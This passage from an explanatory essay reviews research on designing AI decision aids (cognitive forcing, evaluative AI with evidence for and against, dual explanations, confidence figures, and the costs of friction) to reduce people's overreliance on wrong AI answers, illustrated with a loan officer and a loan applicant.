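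A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. It associates questions about assumptions with less than half the odds of accurate feedback, compared with no questions. This analysis may contain a mistake, because it also gives the tasks with planted errors the higher accuracy, although people's raw scores on those tasks were lower. Both reversals would make sense if the model had predicted wrong feedback instead of right feedback. In that case, questions about assumptions led to more accurate feedback than no questions. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak support for either kind of question.

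### Evidence for and against

Both forcing and ordinary explanations start from the AI's recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes leaving the recommendation out. Miller compares two friends: Bluster, who always says what he thinks you should do and then defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. He calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI". When he asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they would rather consult, only three chose Bluster, though this didn't test which friend would lead them to better decisions.

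Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea by asking people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden. The third saw evidence for and against all three prices, again without a prediction. The researchers measured each piece of evidence by its "weight":

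weight of evidence = log(how common the feature is if the hypothesis is true ÷ how common it is if the hypothesis is false).

If 60 percent of high-priced houses and 20 percent of other houses are well built, good construction has a weight of log 3, or about +1.1, in favour of a high price. If 10 percent of high-priced houses and 40 percent of other houses are old, age has a weight of log 0.25, or about −1.4. A well-built old house therefore has slightly more evidence against a high price than for it. Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent, which is doubtful for a house's age and construction.

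People who saw evidence for all three prices made more accurate decisions than the other two groups. They were also less likely than those who saw a prediction to follow the AI when it was wrong, but slightly more likely to reject its answer when it was right.

However, hiding the prediction may be less effective than it appears. Anyone who adds up the weights can work out which price the model favours. Le and colleagues also found that people in the hidden-prediction group relied more on the evidence and less on their own knowledge than the others did. If the model's evidence were misleading, they might be no safer than people who had seen a recommendation.

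Some evidence suggests that dropping the recommendation can protect people from a biased system. In *Just Following AI Orders*, participants decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without advice, they showed no bias. With recommendations from a biased algorithm, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, their decisions stayed unbiased. The flags may have done no harm because people paid little attention to them, in which case a good system's flags would not help much either.

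Evidence without a recommendation also takes time to use. Miller suggests using it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the person has time to explore the options and is accountable for the choice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of medical emergencies, found that an AI summary of patient information did not significantly improve decisions, and neither did adding a recommendation to the summary.

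A dual explanation presents the AI's answer with arguments for and against it. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, dual explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but people who already knew the answer did worse with them than with no explanation.

A language model can write a respectable objection to almost anything, so a dual display may create false balance, making a plainly right answer look like an open question. In the experiment, people with dual explanations accepted about 6 percentage points fewer right answers and 11 points fewer wrong ones than people with one-sided justifications. If those rates held elsewhere, one-sided text would lead to more correct judgements whenever the AI was right more than about 64 percent of the time. A provider could reduce the problem by showing how strong each argument is, as the weights in the house-price experiment do. It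 could also leave out the case against when there is no substantial objection, but it would need a reliable way to identify those cases.

### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is well calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the answers marked "90 percent" are right.

A calibrated confidence figure can help people decide when to rely on themselves. If the officer's own judgement is right 75 percent of the time, he should generally follow answers marked 90 percent and decide for himself on those marked 60. But if the AI is always more likely to be right than he is, he should follow it every time, so the figure doesn't change his decisions. He also can't tell from the figure which 10 of every 100 answers marked 90 percent are wrong. Palod and colleagues give this explanation for the result of a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer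 to the AI's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate.

A badly calibrated confidence figure causes a different kind of error. If only 60 percent of the answers marked 90 percent are right, the officer loses 15 percentage points of accuracy on them by following the AI instead of his own judgement. He makes this mistake by using the figure as intended, while a colleague who ignores it is unharmed. He might notice a flaw in a written argument, but the figure gives him nothing to examine, so only a record of past answers would show that it was too high.

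People's trust ratings do not necessarily show how well the information they were given helped them answer correctly. On the law school entrance test logic questions described earlier, ChatGPT-5 was often very sure of wrong answers. In the revised version of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen and colleagues report that people who saw its probabilities rated their trust at 4.00 out of 5. People who read an expert's explanation instead gave a similar rating, 3.80, but their accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher.

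People may not make full use of an AI's probabilities, even when those probabilities are useful. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated how a simple rule would have performed if it took the AI's answer when its highest probability was well above the second highest, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the people who saw those probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment and applied it to the same answers, so it might do less well on new puzzles. It also helps only if people are willing to let it decide, which is a lot to ask of someone accountable for the decision.

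Wording can express doubt without a number, but in earlier studies hedged answers made people more cautious without always making them more accurate. General warnings may also help. In three experiments set in a medical context, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that such warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's biases. But a general warning, like a label on every reply, doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check.

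### The costs of friction

Forcing takes time. An officer with 60 applications a day who had to wait 30 seconds for each estimate would spend half an hour a day waiting. If three of the estimates were wrong, and waiting reduced his acceptance of wrong estimates from 64 to 48 percent, as in the meal experiment, he would avoid about one error every two days, or one per hour of waiting. This doesn't account for the good estimates he would wrongly reject.

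Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. If the six least certain estimates included two of the three wrong ones, making the officer wait for only those six would take three minutes a day and prevent about one error every three days. This again depends on the model's confidence predicting its errors well.

Buçinca and colleagues say that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. But on average, people liked and trusted the forcing designs only slightly less than plain explanations, and neither difference was significant, though they did find the forcing designs more complex. The stronger evidence for a trade-off is a correlation between liking and trusting a system more and doing worse when it was wrong. This may be because people who trusted the system followed more of its advice, whichever design they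 saw.

Other studies also suggest that people resent the effort. In the fact-checking experiment by Sabouri and colleagues, people least liked the advice that offered competing interpretations, largely because it seemed to take too long. They could skip the advice after giving a first answer, but they asked for it 77 percent of the time. A button that only makes advice optional may therefore change little. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work in which moderate friction gave the best results, because people skimmed when there was too little and found it a burden when there was too much.

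Forcing also does not help everyone equally. Buçinca and colleagues split people by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct choices of ingredient by similar amounts in both groups, from 8 to 29 percent among those who enjoy such thinking and from 9 to 26 percent among the rest. The groups differed on the full decision, which included the replacement. The first group improved from 2 to 11 percent, while the second group's rise from 3 to 6 percent was not significant. In the study of psychiatric risk that *AI Watchdog* cites, forcing failed particularly among people low in need for cognition.

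More deliberation doesn't always help experts. Miller warns against designs that try to override intuition, citing a study of stomach and bowel diagnoses in which doctors did better using intuition than testing hypotheses step by step.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of months of use. The meal experiment took people about 15 minutes and the writing experiment about an hour. Someone who stops to think about a question on the first day may click through it without thinking by the hundredth. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can even worsen uncritical reliance on AI, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. Chatbots also have many chances to persuade someone during a conversation, and *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of forcing as a defence against manipulation over several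 turns.

### Matching the design to the reader

A reader who can check the answer should get whatever makes checking quickest, such as a marked path, a quoted passage, or the entries in the applicant's file beside the figures the model used. If she has relevant skill, it also makes sense to ask for her judgement before she sees the AI's. An experienced doctor has knowledge to compare the suggestion with, and answering first gives her a chance to use it. Arguments against the answer are less useful to her, and may lead her to abandon something she knows.

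Readers who can't check an answer gain little from being told to think harder. A 30-second wait, for example, won't help someone who doesn't know what makes a borrower risky. A dual explanation is a reasonable choice for these readers when accepting a wrong answer would do more harm than rejecting a right one. A confidence figure is simpler and doesn't require them to weigh arguments they may not understand, but someone independent of the provider should test its calibration, because these readers can't.

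Users would often be better off if someone else did the checking. Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to test AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of relying on explanations to win users' trust. Such tests could help users judge how far to trust a system in general, but not whether it is right in their case.

The loan applicant can check only part of the answer. She can compare the lender's record of her payments with her own bank statements better than anyone else, and the screen should make that easy. No display will let her check whether those payments justify a 31 percent risk of default, so for that part the most useful thing on the screen is the phone number of someone who can reverse the decision.
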